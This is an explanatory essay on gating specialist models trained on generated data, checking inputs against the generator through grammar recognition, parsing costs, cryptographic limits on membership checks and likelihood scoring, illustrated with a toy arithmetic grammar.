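# Checking a specialist model's inputs against the generator of its training data

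## Specialist models trained on generated data, and the argument for checking inputs against the generator

Most machine-learning models learn from data that people wrote, photographed or measured, but some learn only from data that a computer program generated. The program may be a grammar that writes out expressions, a set of logical rules, a physics simulator, or a procedure in which a model plays a game against itself. Such a program is called a generator, and a model that learns one fixed task from scratch, using only a generator's output, is called a specialist. Examples include the language model inside AlphaGeometry, a theorem prover for olympiad geometry; game-playing models that learn by self-play; and prior-fitted networks, which train on invented datasets to predict on real ones. Specialists can be large. The models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025),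 which learn to transform program-generated strings, range from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

The makers of a specialist model have the full procedure that generated its training data, so they can check inputs against the generator directly. They can test whether the generator could have produced an input at all (a membership check) or compute how probable the input is under the generator (a likelihood score). A component called the gate then refuses inputs that fail the check or score too low. Models trained on the web usually rely instead on a learned detector, a second model that flags unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can say exactly which inputs resemble their training data. Whether checking against the generator works depends on several assumptions that can fail separately.

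### How a generator makes training data

Take a toy generator for arithmetic. It starts from the symbol E and replaces every E it finds by one of these:

- a digit from 0 to 9, with probability 0.6 (so 0.06 for each digit)
- (E+E), with probability 0.2
- (E*E), with probability 0.2

One run might go from E to (E*E), then to ((E+E)*E), and end at ((3+4)*2). An ordinary calculator routine computes the value, 14, and the string and its value go into the training file as a pair. A million runs produce a training set, and the specialist's task is to get from the string to the value.

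Generation ends with probability 1, even though each E can turn into two. Let q be the probability that the expansion of a single E finishes. With probability 0.6 the E becomes a digit and finishes. With probability 0.4 it becomes two new Es, which both finish with probability q². So q = 0.6 + 0.4q², which has solutions 1 and 1.5. A probability can't be 1.5, so q = 1. Expressions have no maximum length, but the average run is short. Each E produces 0.8 new ones on average, so a run has an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 Es, which give three digits and two operators.

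With 0.4 for a digit and 0.3 for each operator, the solutions become 2/3 and 1. The smaller one is the probability that a run ends, so one run in three never does. Designers often avoid this problem with a cap. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) uses an arithmetic grammar much like the toy one and allows at most six operators, which leaves about 7 million distinct programs after removing duplicates and programs without enough valid outputs. A program with seven operators is valid under the grammar, but the generator can never produce it.

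Larger generators have more of these filters. *Reasoning Core*, a suite by Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), generates planning problems, logic problems, parsing tasks and equations. A single difficulty setting controls properties such as proof depth and plan length, and external solvers verify the answers. Many of its tasks generate candidates and discard some, and the suite kills solver processes that stall. The range of problems such a generator can produce therefore depends on the whole program, including its time limits, and the documented grammar may be a poor guide to that range.

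### What the gate is for

A deployer can want a gate for two different reasons, reliability and restriction of use.

The reliability argument for checking inputs is that specialists tend to fail without any sign of error. Every example in the toy training file ends in a number, so the trained network returns a number for any string it receives. It will return one, right or wrong, even for (12+3), which the grammar cannot generate because it has no two-digit numbers. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, compare this to an 8-bit adder circuit, which overflows past 8 bits and gives a wrong result in a valid form. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, call such errors silent failures.

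How much a model's performance drops outside its training data varies. Voigt and colleagues gave small transformers 1,000 input-output pairs and had them write the arithmetic program that produced them. They trained the models on the 80 percent of programs nearest the centre of a map of program structure and tested them on the outer 20 percent. Success at the first attempt fell from 18.8 percent inside the training region to 13.0 percent outside it. When they split the programs by the shape of the function instead, success was 13.1 percent both inside and outside. An input from outside the training data is therefore a reason to suspect the model's output, but the model doesn't always do worse on such inputs.

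Restriction of use is about requests that the deployer doesn't want served, including those the model would serve well. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, give the example of shopping bots that hand out coding advice. The advice may be excellent, and the shop still doesn't want to provide it. Their experiments show how hard this is with a general model. With only an instruction to refuse everything else, the model turned down 42 percent of unfamiliar kinds of request when the allowed tasks were classification and generation, and 28 percent when they were mathematics and programming. The target was 100. (*Shh, don't say that!*, a 2025 paper on domain certification, goes at the same problem from the output side, with guarantees against answers outside a target domain.)

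A gate can achieve one of these aims without the other. For example, a gate that admits only allowed questions restricts use, but it does little for reliability if the model answers half of those questions wrongly.

### Four sets that are easy to confuse

Suppose a school puts the toy specialist on a homework page, where pupils practise sums and products of whole numbers up to 99 with results up to 1,000. Four sets of inputs are now in play:

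- The intended scope is the set of uses the deployer wants to allow, here the homework problems.
- The support is everything the generator could produce with probability above zero. It is infinite for the toy generator.
- The sample is what the generator did produce when someone made the training file, say a million draws.
- The competence region is the set of inputs on which the trained model behaves as intended.

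Each of the first three inputs below lies in one set and outside the next, and the last lies in the last set and outside the first. The entries in the competence column are invented for illustration, because competence depends on the particular trained network.

| Input | Intended scope | Support | Sample | Competence region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12+3) | yes | no | no | no |
| (((3+4)*2)+5) | yes | yes | probably not | yes |
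| ((7*8)*9) | yes | yes | almost certainly | no |
| ((9*9)*(9*9)) | no, the result is 6,561 | yes | probably not | yes |

The sample column follows from the training distribution, which is how often the generator produces each input in its support. Each additional operator multiplies an expression's probability by 0.2 for the operator and 0.06 for the extra digit. A particular expression with two operators therefore has probability 0.00000864 and should appear eight or nine times in a million draws. For a particular expression with three operators, the expected count is about 0.1, and roughly 90 percent of million-draw training files would not contain it. But nearly a fifth of all draws have three or more operators. The gate therefore has to test against the support, because a gate that looked inputs up in the training file would reject about 18 percent of the generator's fresh output.

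In work on safety monitors, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right, which is what competence region means here. (Müller and colleagues use "competence region" for the inputs whose score on some proxy for incompetence falls below a threshold, which is a fallible estimate of that set.) Guérin and colleagues object to monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data for two reasons. The first is that the training distribution has no clear boundary. When they brightened test photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38, and no step was the obvious place to put the boundary. The second is that the boundary would be the wrong one anyway, since models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

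Knowing the generator resolves the first complaint, at least in principle, because (12+3) is then indisputably outside the support. This is the main attraction of the approach, but it doesn't address the second complaint.

The intended scope can also differ from what the generator makes. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a runway detector for aircraft on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. Before training, they removed the images that fell outside the range of positions and angles they had specified for a landing approach, which left 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64 percent. If they had trained on all the images and checked inputs against the generator, the check would have accepted approaches that the system was never meant to handle.

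### The argument in five premises

The case for the gate can now be set out in full.

- (A) Everything the model learned came from the generator.
- (B) A program can decide membership in the support at acceptable cost.
- (C) The model behaves as trained on the whole support.
- (D) Real requests arrive in the generator's format, or something can put them into that format faithfully.
- (E) Everything in the support is within the intended scope.

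Conclusion: a gate that admits exactly the support enforces the scope.

Reliability and restriction of use depend on different premises. Both need B, because without it there is no gate to run, and D, because even a perfect check gives no protection if the request was mistranslated. Reliability also needs C, but not E, since a correct answer to an unwanted question is still correct. Restriction of use needs E and can largely do without C, since a wrong answer to a homework problem is a nuisance but not a forbidden use. It also needs A, for a reason that is clearest when A is false.

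The conclusion also covers only the inputs that the gate accepts. If a pupil types (12+3), the gate refuses a legitimate request, and the five premises together don't address such refusals.

### Did everything the model learned come from the generator?

For a network that starts from random weights and trains only on the toy generator's output, premise A is true more or less by construction. Such a network is an extreme case of what Stephen Casper (2023) recommends in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, that advanced systems in high-stakes settings have only the knowledge their application requires. Casper distinguishes passive scoping, in which the model learns the desired task and is incapable of anything else, from active scoping, in which someone identifies undesirable abilities and removes them.

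A block-list protects only against what its author thought of. Casper's argument for scoping is largely about failures that nobody anticipated, and an allow-list is better suited to those. In experiments by Yunis and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning taught models to refuse irrelevant requests best when the training examples of such requests were diverse, so the quality of the restriction depended on how well somebody had sampled the requests to be refused. A specialist with a membership gate applies an allow-list both to what the model learns and to the inputs that reach it, and neither requires examples of forbidden requests.

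Casper has two reservations about curated training data. Models trained on it may not be capable enough to be worth using, and a model can probably learn bad things from data that looks benign. The second reservation matters for premise A, which doesn't imply that the model can do only what the generator's rules describe. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a learner with limited computing power can extract more structure from data than the generating program contains. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power would just run the rules. A limited one does better to learn about the patterns that emerge, such as shapes that travel across the grid, which the rules don't describe. Similarly, AlphaZero's short rules and short learning algorithm produce a large network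 of superhuman strength. Finzi and colleagues add that a model may reuse the circuits it forms on one dataset for seemingly unrelated data, though their measure doesn't predict which tasks will benefit.

So premise A gives good assurance about facts but less about skills. The toy specialist cannot have learned a chemical recipe or a person's address, because its data never contained one. But reading the grammar won't show whether its multiplication circuits would be useful for some other purpose, because that depends on the trained network.

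Premise A fails for a general model fine-tuned on a generator's output, though the model may look exactly like a specialist from outside. Jain and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes the insides of small transformers whose earlier abilities they controlled. Some had a known program compiled into their weights. Others had learned to count and index symbols in strings from a probabilistic grammar. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count a different symbol. The old ability generally survived beneath a small transformation, which they call a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore it. Models trained on simple children's stories gave supporting results. Casper collects similar findings for large language models, including one in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid safety training.

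A second kind of failure is newer and easier to overlook, because the model really is trained on the generator's output first. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on the output of simple algorithms: balanced brackets, sorting, removing duplicates and merging two lists. They then trained the models on web text, computer code or informal mathematics. About 2 million procedural tokens, between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the later data, were enough to clearly beat the same training without this first stage. Models given the first stage needed only 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics to match the loss of models trained without it.

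These models were trained first on generated data but learned almost everything from other data. A gate built on the bracket generator would be useless for them because it would admit only strings of symbols that the finished model doesn't use. Jiang and colleagues reset the models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent each symbol) between the two stages, because the generator's symbols correspond to nothing in the text vocabulary. Lacombe and colleagues mix the two kinds of data instead of training on generated data first, and the result for premise A is the same. Their best mixture had one generated token for every two tokens of natural language.

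Jiang and colleagues also distinguish procedural data, which explicit algorithms produce, from synthetic data, which usually comes from trained models. Premise A requires procedural data. If a language model wrote the training set, the set may include whatever that model learned from the web, and no one has a complete description of how the data was generated.

The harm from a failure of premise A depends on the input format. If a fine-tuned general model sits behind the toy gate, it receives only strings of digits, brackets and two operators. Its other abilities are still in the weights, but they are hard to trigger with those characters. If the format allows names, comments or free text, an input can pass the membership check and still trigger something the model learned from other data. Restriction of use needs premise A because a true specialist has much less of this other learning to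 trigger.

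## Deciding exactly whether the generator could have produced an input

Premise B is that a program can decide, with an acceptable amount of computation, whether an input lies in the generator's support. Computer scientists call this problem recognition. A recogniser for a set of strings takes one string and outputs whether it belongs to the set. Recognition is a solved problem and takes very little computation when the generator is built from a simple grammar, but for some other generators it is as hard as breaking a cipher, even for someone who has the full source code.

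### Parsing two strings

The toy arithmetic generator replaces each E by a digit, by (E+E) or by (E*E). To recognise its output, a program can read the string from left to right and undo the replacements. It needs only one routine, which reads a single E:

- If the next character is a digit, that digit is the whole E.
- If the next character is an opening bracket, read an E, then a + or *, then another E, then a closing bracket.
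- Otherwise, reject the string.

The program accepts the string if it can read one E and has no characters left over.

Given the input `((3+4)*2)`, the program reads the first bracket, starts an outer expression and goes on to read its left side. The second bracket starts an inner expression. The next four characters, `3`, `+`, `4` and `)`, complete the inner expression, which becomes the left side of the outer one. The last three, `*`, `2` and `)`, are the outer expression's operator, right side and closing bracket. No characters are left over, so the program accepts the input, having read each of the nine characters once.

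Given (12+3), the program starts an expression and reads 1 as its left side. Only + or * can come next, but the next character is 2, so the program rejects the string without reading the rest.

The successful parse also recovers the choices that the generator must have made: (E*E), then (E+E), then 3, 4 and 2. A likelihood score needs those choices and their probabilities. If the generator caps the number of operators, as Voigt and colleagues did, the program can count operators as it reads. The gate can also repeat any other filter that the generator applies, as long as the filter always gives the same result for the same input. Time limits, like those in the suite by Lacombe and colleagues, don't meet that condition. A borderline problem might get into the training data on a fast machine but not on a slow one, so no check can be exact for such problems.

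### What recognition costs

The amount of computation needed to recognise a string depends on the kind of grammar. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues match each class in the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars, with the weakest machine that can recognise it. The table adds the computation usually needed for a string of n characters.

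| Class of grammar | Example | Machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | b, then any string with an even number of a's | fixed amount of memory | proportional to n |
| Deterministic context-free | the toy expressions | fixed memory plus a stack | proportional to n |
| General context-free | grammars in which a string can have several parses | a stack, plus the ability to follow several guesses | about n³ with standard algorithms |
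| Context-sensitive | some a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | memory proportional to n | always decidable, but can grow exponentially |
| Unrestricted | the output of an arbitrary program | unlimited memory | undecidable in general |

The program needs a stack to check an input against the toy grammar because brackets can nest to any depth, and for every open bracket it must track whether it has read the operator yet. The grammar is deterministic because the next character always shows which rule applies.

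Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built grammars in which the next character reveals very little about which rule produced it. The strings use only three symbols, are typically two or three hundred characters long, and contain many substrings that several rules could have produced. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person with the rules and some scratch paper might need half an hour to check one string.

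To decide whether a grammar could have generated a string, a program fills in a table. For each stretch of the string and each grammar symbol, the table records whether that symbol could have generated that stretch. The program first splits any rule that produces more than two symbols into rules that produce two. It then starts with single characters and works up to longer stretches. A symbol can generate a longer stretch if some rule turns it into two symbols and the table shows that the first can generate the beginning of the stretch and the second can generate the rest. The string is in the language if the start symbol can generate all of it.

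This is the CYK algorithm, named after Cocke, Younger and Kasami. A string of 300 characters has about 45,000 stretches and 4.5 million ways to cut a stretch in two, so the check takes at most a few million steps per rule. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that CYK and a rival method by Earley both take time proportional to the cube of the string's length. By comparison, the transformers that Allen-Zhu and Li trained have 86 million parameters, and one pass over the same 300 characters takes roughly 50 billion arithmetic operations. Even for these awkward grammars, the gate would need much less compute than the specialist.

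The context-sensitive class is a poor guide to how hard an input is to check, because it describes the worst case. A program can check for equal numbers of a's, b's and c's by counting. With a list of the variables that have values, it can also check that every variable has one before an expression uses it. No context-free grammar can express either rule.

The last row covers any generator that someone could program. Running such a generator on every possible sequence of random choices will eventually produce the input if the generator can produce it. But if the input hasn't appeared yet, a later run might still produce it, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop. Limiting the generator's running time makes the problem decidable because the number of possible runs is then finite, but that number can be extremely large.

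### Advice from computer security

Sassaman and colleagues wrote about network software, which also has to handle untrusted input. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. The program should check that the whole input belongs to this language before acting on any part of it, and designers should keep the language simple, at most deterministic context-free.

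There is some evidence that this would help. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues reviewed 47 security flaws reported in the encryption library OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that 35 would not have occurred if the library had followed these principles. Thirteen came mostly from checks scattered through the processing code, and eleven from processing input that the library should have rejected. The estimate is the judgment of people who favour the approach. Developers had hardly adopted it by 2021, as far as Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues could tell in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*.

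A gate in front of a specialist applies this approach to a model. The makers of a specialist can keep the input language simple more easily than most software developers can, because they invent the format along with the generator.

Momot and colleagues advise against repairing bad input. If the toy gate dropped a stray digit from (12+3), the pupil would get the answer to (1+3) with no sign that the input had changed.

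The same literature has several warnings about gates that look correct, the most important being that two parsers may disagree about the same input. Sassaman and colleagues describe a website certificate with a single field that lists an attacker's site, two banks and a wildcard, in that order. OpenSSL returned only the attacker's name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site.

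The gate's parser and the specialist's tokeniser, which turns text into the symbols the network processes, can read the same input differently. Suppose the toy gate uses Python's built-in test for digits, which also accepts digits from other scripts, such as the Arabic-Indic 3. The gate would admit a string containing that digit, and the specialist would receive a symbol that was absent from its training data because the generator never produces it. Android once had a similar flaw, in which one parser verified an app package and another installed it. Momot and colleagues report that the fix included using the same parser for both. A gate can get a similar effect by discarding the string it received and passing on a new one printed from its own parse.

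Disagreement between parsers is also the main reason for the limit on complexity. A program can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars generate the same language, but no program can decide this for context-free grammars in general. For those grammars, it may be impossible to verify that two parsers agree.

A field with two meanings causes trouble even when both parsers work. In the Network Time Protocol, which synchronises computer clocks, one field identified the key for authenticating a message, but one of its values meant that no authentication was required, and any attacker could send that value. A training format that uses 0 for both the number and "unknown" has the same weakness, because the gate accepts 0 as a valid digit either way.

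Finally, the official grammar may be wrong. Ali and colleagues reviewed ten vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020, and in several the input was valid. In one case, a photograph disabled Android phones when set as wallpaper. The file was a valid image, but converting its colours produced an out-of-range value, which made the phone restart, load the wallpaper and restart again. Ali and colleagues conclude that either the grammar has to shrink to what the program handles or the program has to handle everything in the grammar. Premise C raises this problem for a specialist model.

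A gate's grammar can also fail to match the generator, for example because someone copied it from the documentation and missed a filter. The deployer can easily check for strings that the gate wrongly rejects by running the generator a million times and seeing whether the gate accepts every output. But that test can't reveal strings that the gate accepts and the generator never produces.

### When the generator is a program

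Many generators are programs that have no grammar for parsing inputs. They compute an output G(s) from a string of random bits s, called the seed. An input x is in the generator's support if G(s) = x for some seed s.

Checking a single seed is easy: run the generator with it and compare the output with the input in question. Finding a seed that works, or showing that none exists, is a search problem. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a machine trying a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

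("Seed" here means all the random choices in a run, as if from a fair coin. In practice a program may compute all its random choices from one 32-bit number, and then it has at most 4.3 billion different outputs. A gate that took this literally would refuse almost every long expression in the toy language, which is nobody's intention.)

Sometimes the structure of the program makes a search unnecessary. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) studies circuits in which each output bit is 1 if at least one of a few random input bits is 1. A checker can test an output by setting to 0 every input bit that feeds a 0 in the output, and setting the rest to 1. The output is possible if the circuit then produces it. This takes one pass, although computing the exact probability of an output is intractable for some of these circuits.

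Cryptography shows that no such shortcut exists in general. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) defines a pseudorandom generator as a fast deterministic program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from truly random bits. More precisely, for any randomised polynomial-time test D and any positive polynomial p, the probability that D accepts the generator's output differs from the probability that it accepts truly random bits by less than 1/p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

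Suppose a pseudorandom generator G turns k bits into 2k bits, and someone has a fast check M for whether a string is in G's support.

1. There are 2ᵏ seeds, so G has at most 2ᵏ different outputs, while there are 2²ᵏ strings of length 2k.
2. A truly random string of that length therefore lies in the support with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.
3. M is exact, so it accepts every output of G, and it accepts a truly random string with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.
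4. M can therefore tell the output of G from random bits almost perfectly, which contradicts the definition. So M cannot exist.

The argument holds even if the code of G is public. It also rules out approximate checks, because any fast check that accepts G's outputs noticeably more often than random strings would contradict the definition.

The argument assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Goldreich gives the theorem that they exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

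Generators that hide a solution inside a problem raise a similar difficulty to pseudorandom generators, and are more likely to be used to write training data. *The Bright Side of Hardness*, a textbook chapter on complexity theory, sets out the conjecture that for some problems it is easy to generate solved instances that are typically hard for anyone else to solve. For example, a generator could draw a random round trip through all the towns on a map, add some random extra roads, and set the task of finding a round trip that visits every town once. It never has to search for a route because it starts with one. Its support is the set of all maps that have such a route. Deciding whether a map has one is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm is fast on every map.

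Most random maps with plenty of roads are easy to check, but a user can choose a hard one. Sending the seed with the map would make the check trivial, but a user who has the seed already has the route.

### Making the check affordable

The difficulty is recovering the random choices from the output, so one remedy is to write generators that run in both directions. Programmers who test software on random inputs have an old saying that "a generator is a parser of randomness", because it reads a sequence of random choices and builds a value, much as a parser reads characters and builds a tree. Goldstein and Pierce (2022) turned the saying into a theorem in *Parsing Randomness* by separating a generator into a parser and a probability distribution over sequences of choices.

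That parser still runs forwards, from choices to values. *Reflecting on Random Generation* (2023) describes "reflective generators", which can also take a finished value and work out the choices that could have produced it. They need no record of the original run, and they can serve as validity checkers. For the toy generator, the programmer would add an instruction to each rule for taking its result apart. The rule for (E+E) would split an expression into its left and right sides, and the digit rule would accept only a single digit. When the program runs backwards on (12+3), it splits off 12, finds no rule that could have produced it, and stops. The programmer has to write these backward steps, and a pseudorandom generator has no fast ones.

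A designer can also start with the check and derive the generator from it. In *The Search for Constrained Random Generators*, Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues (2025) take a test of validity and construct a generator that can produce every value that passes it and no others. One of their examples is the binary search tree, a data structure that keeps smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. The test for this property is short, but random trees seldom pass it, so generating trees at random and discarding the invalid ones wastes most of the computation. If a specialist's training data came from a generator derived this way, the designer's original test would already serve as the gate.

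When neither approach is practical, the gate can use a looser grammar that accepts every input the generator could have produced, along with some it could not. For the round-trip puzzle, the gate would check that the input is a properly written map but not whether a route exists.

A loose grammar can admit many inputs that the generator could not have produced. If the toy gate checked only that every character is a digit, a bracket, + or *, it would admit 537,824 different five-character strings, of which the generator can produce only 200. But this gate would still reject every request in English, so a loose grammar may be enough to restrict how the model is used, even when it does little for reliability.

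### When the gate has to solve the problem

Some generators limit how hard their problems can be, which is a problem for an exact gate. The suite by Lacombe and colleagues uses a difficulty setting, and SimpleLogic, a family of generated reasoning problems, limits depth.

A generator might start from a solved Rubik's cube and scramble it with at most six turns. Every turn can be reversed, so the generator's support is the set of positions solvable in at most six turns. To decide whether a given cube belongs to that set, the gate has to look for a solution. With 18 possible turns at each step, there are about 34 million sequences of six turns. Searching three turns forward from the given position and three turns back from the solved cube instead covers fewer than 12,000 positions and takes a fraction of a second. But if the search succeeds, the gate has found a solution before the specialist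 receives the cube.

The specialist then has no clear purpose. The same is true of the toy specialist, whose training answers came from an ordinary calculator routine that is faster and never wrong. If a program can produce the right answers at an acceptable cost per request, the deployer should probably use it instead of the model.

A specialist is more useful when the generator got its answers with little computation by working backwards, or when the exact solver is too slow to run on every request. An exact membership check is likely to need a lot of computation in those same cases. The generator for AlphaGeometry's language model draws random premises, deduces what follows from them, and turns the results into theorems with proofs. An exact gate for that generator would have to prove each theorem before passing it to the prover.

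An exact check still makes sense if the constraint is easier than the task. For example, a gate might quickly establish that some six-step plan exists and leave the specialist to find the optimal one. Otherwise, the sensible choice is to drop the difficulty limit, check only the format, and accept that some problems will be harder than any in the training data. For the cube, a program can then test the specialist's answer by carrying out the turns.

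### What models do with ill-formed input

A loose gate, which lets some ill-formed inputs through, does less harm if the specialist handles them well. Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested this on small models.

Allen-Zhu and Li gave their transformers the first 50 symbols of a string and had them write the rest. They then corrupted the opening, giving each symbol a 15 percent chance of random replacement, and counted a completion as correct if it fitted the original opening. Models trained on clean strings succeeded about 30 percent of the time. When the training strings also contained errors, success rose to between 60 and 82 percent, depending on the kind of error. Errors in a tenth of the training strings were enough to produce this improvement.

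Models trained on faulty strings also learned to continue a string the way it began. When Allen-Zhu and Li sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities, the models mostly completed correct openings correctly but always made mistakes after corrupted ones. The high scores came from sampling settings that favour the most probable next symbol.

Training on randomly corrupted data makes a specialist more robust, but it can make the membership check useless. If every symbol in the training data has some chance of being randomly replaced, every string of a length the generator can produce has a probability above zero, so an exact check would exclude almost nothing.

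In the other experiment, from *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on languages defined by two rules. They then gave the networks openings that already broke one rule, so that no valid completion existed, and measured how often the completed string still obeyed the other. For instance, one language consists of some a's followed by equally many b's. The opening bbaab breaks the rule about order, but adding an a makes the numbers equal. The table compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time.

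| Language | Rule that could still hold | Chance | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 7% |
| a's, then as many b's | equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 66% |
| nested round and square brackets | square brackets match | 13% | 54% | 98% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 19% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the networks did, because Mészáros and colleagues counted only completions that ended and reported the best accuracy each network reached. Even so, the networks often did something sensible with impossible input. But the result depends so much on the language and the type of network that a deployer could hardly predict it for a new specialist. None of the networks had learned to refuse, since nothing in their training data required it.

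One could train the specialist to recognise ill-formed input itself, but later theory suggests that this will be unreliable, whereas the CYK algorithm fits on a page and makes no errors. Jerad and colleagues explain that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every regular language, let alone every context-free one, for inputs of all lengths. They prove that transformers can recognise all context-free languages if they repeat some layers more often as the input grows and have enough blank symbols added to the input. The number of blanks grows as the sixth power of the input's length in general, and as the third power for grammars that give each string at most one parse. In their experiments, transformers with repeated layers and added blanks gained 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on the harder languages.

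### What a sound gate guarantees

A gate is sound if it accepts only inputs in the generator's support. Soundness depends on the gate's code and the generator's code, not on the specialist's weights. For a simple grammar, the gate is short enough for people to inspect and even prove correct.

If the gate is sound and the specialist receives exactly what the gate parsed, then the generator could have produced every input that reaches the specialist. This holds even for inputs that an attacker designed to get through, and there is no error rate to estimate. A gate with a looser grammar guarantees only that every input that reaches the specialist obeys that grammar.

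The guarantee doesn't depend on how often the generator would produce an input. Any particular toy expression with 50 operators has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹⁸, so it will almost certainly never appear in a training file, but an exact membership check accepts it just as it accepts (3+4).

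## Scoring how probable an input is under the generator

A deployer may also want to refuse inputs that are possible but so rare that the specialist had little or no training on anything like them. The gate can compute a likelihood score for each input and refuse those below a threshold. For a probabilistic grammar, the score is exact and takes little computation, but interpreting a low score is harder.

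### The inside algorithm

The gate can get a probability from the same table that the CYK algorithm uses, by storing numbers in it instead of yes or no. Nowak and Cotterell (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*, define the inside probability of a grammar symbol over a stretch of a string as the total probability of all the ways that symbol can generate that stretch. Write β(i, X, k) for the inside probability of symbol X over the characters from i+1 to k. Then

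β(i, X, k) = Σ p(X → Y Z) · β(i, Y, j) · β(j, Z, k),

where the sum runs over every rule that turns X into two symbols Y and Z, and over every point j where the stretch can be cut in two. The score is the inside probability of the start symbol over the whole string.

The toy rule that turns E into (E+E) produces five symbols, so the program first splits it. E becomes an opening bracket and A, with probability 0.2. A becomes E and B, B becomes + and C, and C becomes E and a closing bracket, all with probability 1 because no choice remains. For (3+4), the table then fills up like this:

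- `3` and `4` are each an E with probability 0.06.
- `4)` is a C with probability 0.06.
- `+4)` is a B with probability 0.06.
- `3+4)` is an A with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036.
- `(3+4)` is an E with probability 0.2 × 0.0036 = 0.00072.

The probability of the input 7 is a single entry, 0.06. Any particular expression with eight digits has seven operators, so its probability is 0.2⁷ × 0.06⁸, or about 2.15 × 10⁻¹⁵.

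Every toy expression has only one parse, so the program could just multiply the probabilities of the choices. The sum matters when a string has several parses. If the toy grammar had no brackets, it could produce 3+4+2 by expanding either the left or the right side of the first +, and the string's probability would be the sum over both parses. A string of eight digits joined by + would have 429 parses. The inside algorithm adds up their probabilities without listing the parses, and its running time grows with the cube of the string's length, as it does for recognition.

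*An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities* (Stolcke, 1993) gives a version that doesn't require splitting rules and also computes the probability that the generator's output begins with a given string. A gate can use this prefix probability to score an input as it arrives. About 2.4 percent of toy expressions begin with `(1` and none begin with `(12`, so the gate could refuse `(12+3)` at the third character.

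The score should reflect the training data, which may differ from the raw output of the grammar. A cap of six operators would discard about 8 percent of toy runs and raise every remaining probability by about 9 percent, without changing their order. Removing duplicates has a much larger effect, because it reduces the single digits in a million-line training file from about 600,000 lines to ten. The grammar would still give each digit a probability of 0.06, which is then a poor estimate of how often it appears in the training data.

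### A raw threshold is mostly a length limit

Each extra operator-digit pair multiplies a toy expression's probability by 0.012, so the probability falls steeply with length, as the table shows. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so less probable inputs have higher surprisal.

| Digits in the expression | Share of all output | Probability of each expression | Surprisal (bits) | Bits per character |
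|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.06 | 4.1 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.00072 | 10.4 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 6.9% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 29.6 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 1.2% | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 48.7 | 1.68 |

A threshold that rejects roughly the least probable tenth of the generator's output accepts every input with up to six digits and nothing longer, so a program that counts digits would do the same job. Because the score depends only on length, (((3+4)*2)+5) and ((9*9)*(9*9)) get the same score, though the school wants to allow only the first.

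The eight-digit row shows a second problem. A million draws contain about 12,000 eight-digit expressions, so the specialist gets a fair amount of practice on them, yet the chance of seeing any particular one is about two in a billion. The probability of a single input is small whenever there are many inputs of its kind. How much practice the model has had depends on the probability of the whole kind, and computing that requires deciding which inputs count as the same kind.

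In less uniform grammars, the score carries some information beyond length. If the toy generator chose + three times as often as *, an expression with three multiplications would be 27 times less probable than one with three additions. But in a long input, the effect of length can easily mask a few unusual choices.

### Two attempted corrections

The usual correction is to divide the surprisal by the length of the input. In the toy language this reverses the ranking, so that long expressions look the most probable and single digits, which make up 60 percent of the output, look the least probable (last column of the table). If we instead compare each input only with others of the same length, every toy expression gets the same rank.

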